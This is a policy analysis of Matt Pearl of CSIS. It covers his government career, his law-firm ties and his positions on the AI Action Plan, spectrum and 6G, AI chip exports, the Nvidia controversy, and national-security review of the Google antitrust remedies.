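# Matt Pearl on AI policy, cybersecurity and US technology competition with China

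## Matt Pearl's career and his work at CSIS

Matt Pearl is a lawyer and former US government official who directs the Strategic Technologies Program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington. The program researches cybersecurity, telecommunications and emerging technologies. Pearl writes and speaks mostly about how the United States should compete with China in technology, a subject that includes AI, advanced chips, mobile networks and defending them all against hackers. Since May 2025 he has also advised clients at a law firm.

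Matt Pearl's views get attention largely because of his previous jobs in government. He spent more than ten years at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates US communications, and then joined the staff of the National Security Council (NSC) in the White House. He has testified before a Senate committee, and CSIS lists about twenty press articles that cite him, in outlets such as CNBC, the Financial Times and the Washington Post. Most of his government experience was in telecommunications, where he helped run policy on mobile networks. He is mostly an outside analyst on AI, though he knows how the White House works.

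### Law school, the courts and the FCC

Pearl earned his law degree from Yale in 2010. He then clerked for two federal judges, Lawrence Kahn of the district court in northern New York and Harris Hartz of the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit. Clerks research cases and help judges draft opinions, and the job is a common first step for lawyers who go on to work in government.

He then joined the FCC's Wireless Telecommunications Bureau, where he rose to associate bureau chief. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he was an affiliate "in a personal capacity" from 2014 to 2020, lists his earlier roles at the bureau as honors attorney in the broadband division, then legal advisor, then assistant bureau chief. His Harvard page listed communications law, internet governance, social media, cybersecurity, and administrative and constitutional law as research interests, but not AI.

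The bureau works with spectrum, the radio frequencies that governments assign to mobile networks, satellites and other users. Two strong transmitters on the same frequency in the same place drown out each other's signals, so someone has to decide who may transmit where. In the United States, the FCC licenses private companies and other non-federal users, while the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, manages the frequencies that the military and other federal agencies use.

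Much of Pearl's work consisted of what the FCC calls spectrum transitions, which are necessary because nearly every useful frequency is already in use. Officials pick a band, establish what its current users need, and decide whether those users should move or share and who will pay. They then write technical rules on power and interference, and the FCC usually auctions licences to the new users. In *America Offline?*, his written testimony to the Senate, Pearl (2025) put the proceeds of 100 auctions since 1994 at more than $233 billion, with running costs below 1% of that sum. The FCC's power to hold auctions lapsed in March 2023, and Congress has since restored it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*.

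According to a biography that the Practising Law Institute, a legal training body, published during his White House years, Pearl managed transitions in the 3.45 GHz, 3.5 GHz and C-band frequencies and in several much higher "millimeter wave" bands, along with many of the bureau's nearly two million licences. Satellite companies had long used the C-band, and mobile operators wanted it for 5G. Bids for its lower part came to more than $81 billion, and Pearl told the senators that this was the largest spectrum auction in history and probably the largest auction of any kind. He credited "our efforts", accurately, since the FCC's commissioners vote on the rules and staff such as Pearl prepare and carry them out. The auction is good evidence that he can manage a complicated transfer between hostile parties, but weaker evidence about his judgement on what the policy should have been.

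### At the National Security Council

Pearl joined the NSC in the early 2020s, after two clerkships and a decade at the FCC. Under President Biden, he was the council's director for emerging technologies and also served the deputy national security advisor as a special advisor. The NSC advises the president on national security and coordinates the departments that carry out the president's decisions. Its staff directors command no agencies and have small budgets. They bring together officials from different departments, try to get them to agree on a text, and take disputes they can't settle to more senior people.

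Pearl continued to work on spectrum at the NSC, where he oversaw policy on spectrum and satellites, including military uses such as electronic warfare. CSIS (2025) credits him with leading work on the National Spectrum Strategy and a presidential memorandum on the same subject. Spectrum policy requires agencies to coordinate because the Defense Department holds frequencies that mobile companies want, and neither the FCC nor NTIA can simply order the military off them.

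Pearl also helped to launch the US Cyber Trust Mark, a label for internet-connected household devices that meet set security standards. The White House promoted the label, but the FCC had to set up the scheme, including finding organisations to administer it and laboratories to test the products. In August 2024, the FCC was still collecting comments on how to keep the administrators neutral, whether to recognise laboratories abroad, how to handle complaints and how to run a public registry of devices, according to the law firm Wiley's *Wireless Roundup* (2024). Pearl left the NSC that month, before labelled products went on sale.

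He also worked on an international joint statement of principles for 6G, the generation of mobile networks after 5G. Companies and governments negotiate the technical standards for each generation years before anyone builds the network. Such a statement isn't binding, but it is meant to get friendly governments to agree on what they want, above all security, before detailed negotiations start.

The part of his NSC portfolio closest to his current subjects was the security review of foreign investment, which CSIS says included the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States and Team Telecom. The committee examines foreign purchases of American businesses and can recommend that the president block one. Team Telecom is a group of agencies that advises the FCC on foreign ownership in communications. A former Justice Department official who oversaw that work told Lawfare, a publication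 on law and national security, that it dealt with foreign investment and with national security and law enforcement risk in US communications infrastructure. Someone in Pearl's position would have seen many commercial deals that carried security risks the companies had no reason to consider.

Investment review governs what foreign investors may buy in the United States, while export controls require a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department administers the controls on advanced AI chips. None of Pearl's biographies lists export controls among his NSC duties.

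Pearl left the NSC in August 2024, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Matt Pearl* and a profile from WIA, the Wireless Infrastructure Association, a trade group. The two profiles share much of their wording and probably go back to one text that Pearl supplied, so they do not independently confirm the date, but nothing contradicts them. He was therefore out of the White House about five months before the Biden administration issued its best-known chip rule, the AI diffusion rule, in its last days in January 2025. The public record does not show whether he worked on earlier drafts, so it would be wrong to treat him as one of the rule's architects. CSIS announced his appointment on 21 January 2025 and called the NSC his most recent post, and Axios' *Tech Policy* (2025) repeated this, which could easily give the impression that he had stayed until the end of the administration.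 His profiles list no job between August and January.

### The Strategic Technologies Program

At CSIS, Pearl took over from James Lewis, who had built a reputation over decades of work on cyber policy, export controls and technological competition with China. Lewis is now a non-resident senior adviser to the department that houses Pearl's program, and he has appeared as a guest on Pearl's podcast, for instance in CSIS's *Quantum Statecraft*.

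CSIS's *Strategic Technologies Program* page lists cybersecurity, digital governance, 5G and telecommunications, surveillance and privacy, and the role of technology in conflict as the program's subjects. The 2025 announcement added data centres, space commerce, digital assets and quantum computing. CSIS lists only four resident members for this wide remit: Pearl, his deputy Lauryn Williams, associate fellow Taylar Rajic, and Kuhu Badgi, who is both coordinator and research assistant. Another sixteen people are outside affiliates.

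AI is only one of the program's topics, and CSIS has a separate group for it, the Wadhwani AI Center. Much of what CSIS publishes on AI therefore comes from people who do not work for Pearl, and it should not be attributed to him. The program and the center both belong to the Economic Security and Technology Department, which got a new vice president, Chris Fall, in October 2026 (CSIS, 2026).

CSIS as an institution takes no policy positions. Pearl said this at the start of his Senate testimony and added that the views in it were his own. His positions therefore have to be identified from work that carries his name.

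Most of that work is short, usually a commentary, which is an opinion article on a current event. The commentaries he writes alone, such as *National Security Cannot Be an Afterthought in Antitrust Enforcement* (Pearl, 2026), and his Senate testimony are the best guide to what he thinks. He has also co-written commentaries, including one on satellite spectrum with Clayton Swope in July 2025 and one on Nvidia with A'ndre Gonawela in November 2026. It is fair to attribute the argument of a joint piece to him, but not to assume that every sentence is his. Pearl was also one of twelve contributors to a July 2025 CSIS collection of reactions to the Trump administration's AI plan, and only his own contribution should be taken as his view.

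CSIS also publishes question-and-answer papers called "Critical Questions", which explain a policy to readers who have not followed it. Pearl and Badgi wrote one in October 2026 on the FCC Covered List, which lists communications equipment that the government judges a security risk. These papers are more explanation than advocacy, but the authors still choose the questions and give their own answers.

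The podcast is harder to use as evidence of Pearl's own views. He has hosted CSIS's *Cache Me If You Can* since it began in 2025, and its stated purpose is to examine how the United States can lead in innovation. A host sometimes asks questions based on views he doesn't hold, and the guest supplies most of the opinions. CSIS credits Pearl on only three of the ten episodes it listed between 22 April and 2 October 2026, and Williams appears in the other seven. Some episodes reuse other material. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud and Sovereign AI, Explained* is a recording of an event at which Pearl talked with Bill Whyman about Whyman's paper on governments that want control over their own cloud computing, and the recommendations are Whyman's. Other episodes are commentaries read aloud, so the same text can appear twice in a list of Pearl's work.

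Events and press quotations give the least information about Pearl's views. A panel's title shows what he thinks is worth discussing but little about his answer. News stories quote a sentence or two that a reporter chose from a longer conversation, which can show that he held a view on a certain date but seldom why.

The list of Pearl's output can also make his record look more substantial than it is. In autumn 2026, four entries on his CSIS page dealt with antitrust: a podcast on 28 October, a commentary and a public event on 5 November, and a second podcast, with Lewis, on 11 November. Only the commentary was a written argument.

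### The law-firm post

In May 2025, less than four months after his CSIS appointment, Pearl took a second job in the Washington office of Jenner & Block, a large law firm. He is Of Counsel, meaning he has a continuing tie to the firm but is neither a partner nor an associate. The firm's announcement, *Former White House National Security Council Emerging Technologies Director and Special Advisor* (2025), listed him in its practice groups both for communications, internet and technology and for critical and emerging technologies. Pearl said in the announcement that he looked forward to drawing on his time at the White House and the FCC to help clients with spectrum policy, global standards, cybersecurity, cloud and data centre infrastructure, and supply chain security.

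These are also his research subjects. He has written for CSIS on satellite spectrum and on the FCC's list of risky equipment, and he has hosted a CSIS discussion of cloud policy. According to WIA, his legal work includes advising clients on how to "engage strategically with decisionmakers" at the White House, in Congress, at the FCC and elsewhere. He tries to persuade the same officials in his CSIS work. Advising clients on how to approach an agency is different from lobbying it, and none of his profiles describes him as a lobbyist. His legal work overlaps less with antitrust and chip export controls, the subjects that have drawn the most attention to him lately. Jenner & Block lists neither in its description of his practice, although "emerging technology regulation" could include both.

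Arrangements like this are common in Washington, where think tanks and law firms both want people who know the current business of government. Nothing in the public record suggests that Pearl has done anything improper or that a client has shaped anything he wrote, but outsiders have little information to check. The firm's pages on Pearl do not name his clients. His CSIS biography, as of November 2026, does not mention the law firm, and his profile at the firm does not mention CSIS, though WIA's page lists both jobs.

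In its *Ethics & Accountability* statement, CSIS says it has "strict conflict-of-interest policies and procedures" for staff and affiliates, promises to name its donors, and says it does not lobby or represent private interests before the government. The statement does not explain what those policies require of a scholar with outside clients, so Pearl may well have disclosed the post internally and received approval for it. Brookings, another Washington think tank, is more explicit. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) requires its people to disclose outside activities on their public expert pages if the activities need approval and are relevant to their Brookings work. Pearl could easily add a similar disclosure to his CSIS page. It would matter most for his work on spectrum and telecommunications, which he knows best and where his clients are most likely to have money at stake.

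## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the infrastructure behind it

On 23 July 2025, the Trump administration published the AI Action Plan, its strategy for US leadership in AI, and President Trump signed three executive orders that put parts of it into effect. In his commentary that month, Pearl wrote less about AI than about whether the federal government could carry out such a large plan, a question his years at the FCC and the NSC had prepared him for.

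### What the plan contains

The plan is 23 pages long and has three parts, according to a summary by CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University. The first part, on innovation, recommends that agencies cut regulations that slow AI down, support open models (which anyone can download and run) and use more AI themselves. The second is about building data centres, chip factories and a bigger electricity grid. The third is about selling American AI to allies while keeping advanced chips away from rivals. Nearly all of the plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies, so on its own it changed little.

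The executive orders gave agencies actual instructions. The infrastructure order speeds up federal permits for data centres and their power supply and makes federal land available. In CSIS's *Experts React* (2025), a collection of short responses to the plan, Kirti Gupta noted that a project needs at least $500 million in private capital to qualify for the order's financial help, such as loans and tax breaks.

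The export order required the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program within 90 days. Groups of companies propose full-stack export packages of US chips, software, models and services, which foreign buyers can choose instead of Chinese AI. The government helps finance the packages it approves.

The third order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", uses federal purchasing to address what the administration sees as ideological bias in language models. Under the plan, government contractors should use only models that are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", but companies can still sell other models to everyone else.

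The plan also recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they decide where to send federal money. This would discourage state AI laws without preempting them (overriding them with federal law). The Senate struck a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill on 1 July 2025 (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). The magazine Reason (2025) later reported on a leaked draft order for a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws, and Trump signed a version of it in December 2025. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so these laws stay in force unless Congress or a court overrides them. Pearl has made no traceable public statement on preemption.

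### Pearl's reading of the plan

In his two-paragraph contribution to the CSIS collection, Pearl notes that the plan and the orders contain a "massive amount of text" on improving the US position in AI but, by his count, only two "relatively offhand" mentions of China. He still considers China the main reason for the effort, because the export packages are meant as an alternative to a competitor's products and China is the only real competitor. He also connects the support for open models to the release of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and the cybersecurity measures to the Salt Typhoon hacks.

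He is probably right about the motive, but the plan treats China more seriously than he suggests. According to CSET's outline, it tasks agencies with countering Chinese influence in international standards bodies and testing Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party directives.

The rest of his comment is about implementation. Pearl lists the government's tools: diplomacy, procurement and spending, regulation and deregulation, intelligence, and the military. Different departments control them, and one department can easily undo another's work. He therefore wants a "savvy group of professionals" in the White House with the power to call the agencies together and decide how to carry out the plan. Those decisions should be final, so companies and allies can adjust to them. He thinks it matters less whether this job goes to the NSC, which has traditionally done it, or to some other body.

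Pearl's point about finality is more useful than his point that success depends on implementation, which is true of almost any plan and which several of his colleagues also made. Matthew Borman, writing in the same collection, asked whether the government would process export licences for advanced chips while it was still evaluating the packages, and whether an approved package would need a licence as well. A company can hardly promise a foreign customer a data centre without knowing the answers. Navin Girishankar, who then led the CSIS department that houses Pearl's program, gave two more examples of unsettled policy. Tariffs kept changing, which made parts harder to get, and the administration had changed its export controls on advanced chips without fully reassessing the security risks.

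Pearl's indifference about which body does the work is harder to accept. The NSC already has a routine for settling disputes between departments, and a new team would have to build one. Three officials wrote the plan, and each had some claim to be in charge: Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office; David Sacks, who advised the president on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. Girishankar thought the job needed a redesigned role for the NSC and the National Economic Council, its counterpart for economic policy. Pearl might reply that a formal process is of little use if the president ignores it.

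Pearl ends by writing that there is "no doubt" China will take a "consistent, measured, and coordinated approach". He offers no evidence for this, and China's record is mixed. Pearl says elsewhere that China has spent tens of billions of dollars on Huawei, its largest maker of telecoms equipment. But in November 2020 Chinese regulators suddenly halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, and the government then tightened the rules on its technology companies for about two years before easing off. Pearl's advice doesn't depend on his claim about China, because agencies that work against each other would slow the United States down however well China was organised.

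In the same CSIS collection, Pearl's predecessor, James Lewis, argued more boldly that export controls won't preserve the American lead, since other countries will develop AI with or without US help. He said the United States should therefore build AI infrastructure around the world, so that American companies capture the growing market before Chinese ones do. But export controls could still help preserve the lead, because even if China develops AI anyway, as it may well do, it could do so more slowly without the best chips. Lewis himself supported "reasonable restraints on chip manufacturing". Pearl takes no side in his comment on how much to sell and how much to withhold, and the White House team he describes could carry out either policy.

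### Data centres and their electricity bills

Pearl agrees with the administration that the country needs many more data centres. "We cannot remain competitive in AI if we lose this physical infrastructure race," he said at a CSIS event on 25 June 2026 (Larkin, 2026, *Experts Emphasize Community Involvement in Data Center Decisions*). He argued that computing power is the key to economic growth, scientific discovery and military supremacy.

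The government has taken some of the steps the plan called for. In 2025 the Energy Department identified four federal sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee, as candidates for very large AI data centres with their own power generation, according to *Powering Innovation*, a CSIS report by Pearl's colleagues Sujai Shivakumar and Shruti Sharma. But about 60% of the data centres due for construction in the United States face delays because of supply chains, permits or access to power, as Larkin (2026) wrote in *Experts Discuss Importance of Data Centers to Innovation*. Local opposition has blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion.

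Some of that opposition is about electricity bills. Leslie Abrahams, an energy specialist at CSIS, raised this concern in July 2025 in the same collection as Pearl. A utility that builds power plants and lines for a data centre can spread the cost across all its customers, including households. The infrastructure order makes construction cheaper for technology companies and redirects public money towards their projects, but Abrahams found nothing in it that makes them pay for the electricity supply they need.

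Pearl has been more sympathetic to the industry. In February 2026 he interviewed Chris Kim of Equinix, a large data centre company, for *Beyond the Cloud*, an episode of his podcast Cache Me If You Can. Summing up the conversation, Pearl referred to "the misconception that data centers shift infrastructure costs to local rate payers". Kim's evidence was an Amazon-commissioned study, which found that the company's data centres more than covered their costs, and statements from two utilities, Dominion Energy and Duke Energy, that large users had held down other customers' costs.

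Both sides can be right at different times. A data centre that uses spare capacity helps pay for the existing grid, which can lower everyone's bills. Once the utility has to build new capacity, other customers may pay more unless regulators assign the cost to the data centre. Kim said only that costs hadn't shifted "so far", and his sources all have an interest in the answer. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered regional grid operators to connect large users faster while protecting other customers from undue risks, according to CSIS's *Will New FERC Orders Unlock Electricity for Data Centers?* (2026), so it evidently thought the risk was real. "Misconception" was too strong, though in the same episode Pearl also called public concerns about data centres "legitimate" and said that companies and government had to address them.

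Pearl took a clearer position on energy policy. He wants the government to support several new sources of power without favoring one, and to make small nuclear reactors easier to deploy, because any nuclear project is very difficult in the United States.

Amazon paid for the 25 June event (CSIS, *Data Centers and the Future of AI Infrastructure*, 2026) and supported an earlier one on 4 June at which Pearl was a panellist (CSIS, *Data Centers, AI, and the Future of U.S. Strategic Competitiveness*, 2026). Pearl's legal practice also covers data centres. CSIS disclosed the funding, but these ties are a good reason to prefer independent evidence on who pays for the power. Shivakumar and Sharma, whose CSIS report had no direct sponsor, also favour building more data centres, but they want states to tie tax breaks to measurable public benefits. They estimate that a typical large site supports up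 to 1,500 workers during construction and a little over 50 permanent jobs. Pearl's podcast summary instead used a $727 billion estimate of the industry's contribution to GDP, which came from a study sponsored by a data centre trade group.

### Selling American AI abroad

The export packages need money as well as coordination. Erin Murphy pointed out in the 2025 CSIS collection that the plan relied partly on the US International Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invests in poorer countries. The 2018 law that created the agency steered it towards commercially viable projects in low- and lower-middle-income countries, where such projects are scarce. Girishankar wanted a much larger fund because China already offers competing deals in those markets.

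The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, and American companies have planned very large projects there. These include Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States, and a $5 billion Amazon investment in Saudi Arabia, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). In early March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Data centres are large and hard to defend against drones, so a country that hosts American AI infrastructure may also be hosting a military target. Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, disputes the conclusion of many in Washington that AI computing should move somewhere safer.

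On 6 March 2026 the Financial Times cited Pearl in its story on the strikes, and on 16 June Fortune cited him in a story about the G7's reliance on American AI and Chinese energy supply chains. The CSIS list of his press appearances gives only the headlines, which show the topics he discussed but not his conclusions. The G7's reliance on American AI complicates the export programme, since allies that worry about it may not want to buy all of their American AI in one package.

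### Spectrum, 6G and AI

Pearl's most detailed arguments about AI infrastructure are about spectrum. On 19 February 2025, five months before the plan, Pearl testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing on how delays in spectrum auctions harm US jobs and the country's ability to compete with China. The FCC still had no power to hold auctions at the time.

In his written testimony, *How Spectrum Auction Delays Give China the Edge and Cost Us Jobs*, Pearl argued that AI services on phones will send far more data over mobile networks. Much of it will be uploads, which today's networks handle less well than downloads. He warned that without more spectrum, American companies would struggle to develop these services and the country could lose control of a strategic technology. He cited the 700 MHz band, which the United States auctioned in 2008, before any other country. Operators used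 it to build 4G networks quickly, and Pearl credits this with a "decisive role" in the success of American apps such as Uber and Airbnb. That overstates its effect, since both companies started before the country had national 4G networks and also benefited from American phones, investors and a huge home market.

Pearl was more convincing on the military, which uses most of the frequencies that mobile companies want. He distinguished the military's capabilities from the particular frequencies it uses for them. The air force's AWACS radar planes, for example, entered service in 1977, and a modern replacement could do more with less spectrum. Several allies already run 5G alongside many of the same American military systems, in bands that the United States has not auctioned. The law also forbids transferring military spectrum unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs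 certify that the armed forces will keep their essential capabilities.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, spoke after Pearl and called the spectrum race with China an illusion. China reportedly plans to give mobile companies up to 1,500 MHz more mid-band spectrum than the United States by the mid-2030s. (Mid-band frequencies offer a good balance of range and capacity.) But according to Clark's statement in *Senate Hearing 119-116*, the Chinese government can force those companies off the air whenever the army needs the frequencies, and it keeps special units of officers and reservists to do this. He added that American forces will need more spectrum, both for missile defence and to practise jamming and deceiving Chinese sensors. The studies he disputed included a 2023 CSIS paper by Lewis.

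Clark's point about China only slightly weakens Pearl's argument. A Chinese operator that sometimes has to make way for the army can still use its frequencies the rest of the time, and its customers can still build products on the network. The point about new military needs is harder to answer. The AWACS example shows that an old system could use spectrum more efficiently, but not that enough spectrum will be left over once the military adds new systems. Both men accept that commercial and military users can share some bands. They mostly disagree about speed. Pearl wanted Congress to set targets and deadlines, while Clark wanted engineers to have time to find out which bands can be shared at all.

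Congress largely sided with Pearl. Its July 2025 budget law revived the FCC's spectrum auctions and required the agency to auction at least 800 MHz by 2034. Slater and Emper (2026) consider even this inadequate in *U.S. Needs More Commercial Spectrum to Lead on AI & Reindustrialization*.

Pearl returned to the subject in May 2026 with Taylar Rajic, in CSIS's *Spectrum, 6G, and the Future of AI Leadership*. They argue that AI is moving from chatbots to drones and robots, which can't wait for a distant data centre to respond. A computer on the device responds faster but has limited battery and processing power. Edge computing is a compromise that puts the computers close to the user, connected by a fast wireless network. Rajic and Pearl expect 6G, due around 2030, to provide that network, and want large unbroken blocks of spectrum for it in the 4 GHz and 7 GHz bands. They warn that the United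 States was slow to release mid-band spectrum for 5G, while China moved faster and Huawei spread around the world.

The argument works better for robots than for AI in general. Rajic and Pearl list model training among the activities that increasingly need fast, low-latency connections, but Kim had explained on Pearl's podcast that training can happen almost anywhere and that the data mostly arrives over fibre-optic cable. The lesson from 5G is also incomplete. Pearl told the Senate that Huawei had enormous subsidies, and more American spectrum would not have cancelled those out. Rajic and Pearl also don't estimate how much wireless traffic AI will create, and the case for any particular amount of spectrum depends on that. Bubley (2026) argues in *Winning in 6G Will Not Require More Spectrum* that the government should instead concentrate on sharing spectrum and on efficiency.

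Older and newer users also compete for satellite spectrum. In July 2025, Pearl and Clayton Swope asked the FCC to relax power limits that protect older, high-orbit satellites from interference by newer low-orbit constellations. They wrote in CSIS's *Modernizing Satellite Spectrum Rules Is Key to U.S. Space Leadership* that better technology had made the limits outdated, and that changing them would let American companies serve more customers with the same satellites and compete better with Chinese constellations. The FCC scheduled a vote on new limits for 30 April 2026, according to CSIS's *Unleashing Market Forces for Spectrum Use in Space* (2026).

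Spectrum also offers the best public test of the condition Pearl set for the AI Action Plan. After the budget law passed, he and Grace Koh, a lobbyist for the network equipment company Ciena, wrote *Why the Administration Needs to Deliver on Spectrum* for CSIS. They argue that the AI race depends on how widely a country uses AI across its economy as well as on who has the best models, and that such wide use requires mid-band spectrum. At least 500 MHz of the spectrum the law demands must come from federal agencies, and Pearl and Koh expect those agencies to resist. Many have their own spectrum offices, whose staff prove their worth by defending the agency's frequencies. Pearl and Koh suggest closing some of these offices, moving expertise to NTIA and the FCC, and having the White House back those two bodies with "zero tolerance for foot-dragging".

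They praise the White House for its focus on implementation and say that the responsible agencies are moving quickly. But Pearl had also wanted decisions that agencies would treat as final, and he was still urging the White House to overcome their resistance. He had also become more interested in who does the work. In July 2025 he thought the choice of coordinating body mattered less than its authority, but with Koh he later argued that the way agencies organise their staff can determine whether they cooperate at all.

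## Competition with China: AI chips, Nvidia and the Google antitrust cases

American policy on selling AI chips to China has changed several times since Pearl joined CSIS, and he has written little about it. His most developed argument about competition with China concerns antitrust law. In November 2026, he proposed that before the government goes ahead with a case against a large technology company, national security officials study how the case might help the company's Chinese rivals.

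### AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 extended the controls to most of the world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Every other country faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, though trusted companies could apply to exceed it. The rule was meant to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries and to keep the largest data centres under the control of the United States and its allies. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, objected that the capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the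 rule.

A week after the rule came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests. DeepSeek said the final training run of the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. It trained that model on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the export rules. Opponents of the export controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. Supporters replied that the H800, which Washington had since banned, was still powerful, and that DeepSeek's founder had named the chip restrictions as the company's main problem.

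Pearl does not appear to have taken a position on the diffusion rule, and he mentioned DeepSeek only in passing in his comment on the AI Action Plan.

The administration has since moved towards allowing chip sales to China. In August 2025, Trump let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips there in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) wrote that this turned the controls into "something like a bargaining chip". In January 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences for a stronger chip, the H200, case by case. Sellers must show that the exports won't reduce supply for American customers and that the Chinese buyers have passed a screening, according to Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026). Some Republicans in Congress wanted to restrict these sales.

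Pearl has not said publicly whether he supports them. His earlier call for final decisions implies criticism of the government's handling of them, because chip policy has remained unsettled.

### Nvidia and its chief executive

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, after reports that a suspected Chinese intelligence operative had targeted him. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him on 23 November and said, citing input from senior US officials, that his return posed no national security risk.

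Between those two events, Pearl and Gonawela (2026) argued in *The Nvidia Controversy Should Put Corporations on High Alert* that protecting executives and planning for their sudden departure are now national security issues for companies at the centre of US-China competition.

The market's reaction gives their point about succession some support. Nvidia's shares fell sharply while Huang was out and rose about 34% by midday on the day he came back, and Nolan reports that some investors had worried about the wider AI industry without him. But share prices reflect investors' expectations, and Nvidia's chip designs had not changed. The board's behaviour is better evidence, because a board with a permanent successor ready would have been harder to pressure. Its chair told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, then reversed himself within days, and Trump said he had "convinced"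 the board.

Protecting executives is partly the government's job, because a company can't protect an executive from a threat it hasn't heard of. The Lowy Institute's *Jensen Huang's affair exposes Silicon Valley's national security power* reports that Trump knew about Huang's contact months before the public did, and that Washington has no set rules for such cases. Officials have to decide when to warn the company, whom to tell, and what to do if the executive is the person who would normally receive the warning.

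Nvidia announced that it had formed a National Security and Export Control Committee, made up entirely of independent directors, to oversee trade compliance and national security risks. It is also looking for a chief compliance officer, and a separate committee of independent directors is still investigating the reported intelligence effort. These steps should improve oversight, but the announcement contains no succession plan.

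A Foreign Affairs article, quoted in Political Wire's *The Real Nvidia Scandal* (2026), argued that the scandal's real lesson was about export controls, which it called "riddled with loopholes, hobbled by incapacity and infighting". Better corporate security would not fix those problems. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) warned that any response should rest on evidence. This is good advice while the investigations continue, including for Pearl and Gonawela, who wrote within days of the resignation. But their recommendations are sensible whatever the investigators find, since any company that depends heavily on one person should plan for losing them.

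### The two Google rulings

US law allows a company to have a monopoly but not to keep it by unfairly shutting out competitors. When a judge finds that a company has done this, the judge can order a structural remedy, which breaks up the company, or a behavioural remedy, which requires it to change its conduct. In two cases, federal judges found that Google had violated the law but declined to break up the company.

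The search case was mostly about default search engines. In 2021, Google paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $26 billion to be the default. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally used such contracts to protect its monopoly. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, but banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

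The advertising case concerned the software that websites use to sell advertising space and the exchange where advertisers bid for it. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised both markets. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell the exchange, but in September 2026 she refused to order a sale. She instead ordered a "litany of behavioral fixes" that limit how far Google can favour itself over other advertising companies, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*.

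Critics of Google thought both judges had been too lenient. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complained that the judges had left Google with its competitive weapons. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. Behavioural remedies also tend to produce further disputes. More than a year after Mehta's decision, Google told his court that the enforcers wanted measures beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

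### Pearl's proposal

In his November commentary for CSIS, Pearl argues that antitrust remedies can change the US position in technology relative to China, and that national security experts should assess these effects before the government commits to enforcement. He complains that nobody properly assessed what the proposed remedies would do to American technology.

Huxiu's *谷歌反垄断案背后* (2026), a detailed Chinese exposition of the essay, explains Pearl's reasoning. He approves of how Mehta considered whether selling Chrome or sharing data could create security holes or expose Americans' sensitive information. But he thinks the court also needed to know how each remedy would affect the ability of Google and other US companies to invest in and distribute AI.

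Pearl's procedure would apply to foundational technologies, such as AI, advanced chips and data centres. Antitrust enforcers would analyse competition as they do now, asking whether the company shut out competitors and how this hurt consumers. A company that wanted the government to consider national security would have to name the capability or infrastructure at risk and explain how the case would damage it, because simply invoking China would not be enough. Security officials would then assess that claim independently. The government would use both analyses to decide whether and when to proceed, and which remedy to seek.

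Pearl would let security affect an antitrust case only if the government found that the concern was real and compelling. He does not want to exempt anyone from antitrust law or make room for political interference.

*Beyond Economics*, a 2024 report by other CSIS researchers, had already raised the worry behind Pearl's proposal, complaining that the administration's approach to antitrust discounted competition with China. Pearl adds a way to test such claims, and the best part of it is the burden he puts on companies. Under his procedure, Google would have had to explain how the Justice Department's proposals would harm national security when it made that claim in March 2025.

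### How it would work for Chrome

A forced sale of Chrome is a good test of the procedure. The competition argument for a sale was serious, because a new owner could have sent Chrome's search traffic to another search engine. Mehta found in 2024 that about half of American search queries came through defaults that Google's contracts covered, and another 20% through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves.

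Google would then have to name a capability at risk. It might choose its Gemini AI models, since Chrome lets Google put them in front of billions of people. The argument would be roughly that if Google sold Chrome, Gemini would lose users, Google would earn less and invest less in AI, and customers abroad would choose Chinese models instead.

Security officials would check each link, and the last one looks weak. Chrome would still exist after the sale, and its users abroad would have no obvious reason to switch to a Chinese product. The buyer might also be another American AI company. An OpenAI executive testified in 2025 that OpenAI would be interested in buying Chrome, and Perplexity, an AI search company, offered $34.5 billion for it. If OpenAI bought Chrome, it might gain what Google lost, with little change for the United States as a whole.

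Google could make a stronger claim about cybersecurity. Its engineers find and fix flaws in Chrome and do much of the work on Chromium, the open-source code that Microsoft's Edge and many other browsers also use. If a less capable company owned Chrome, billions of people could become easier to hack.

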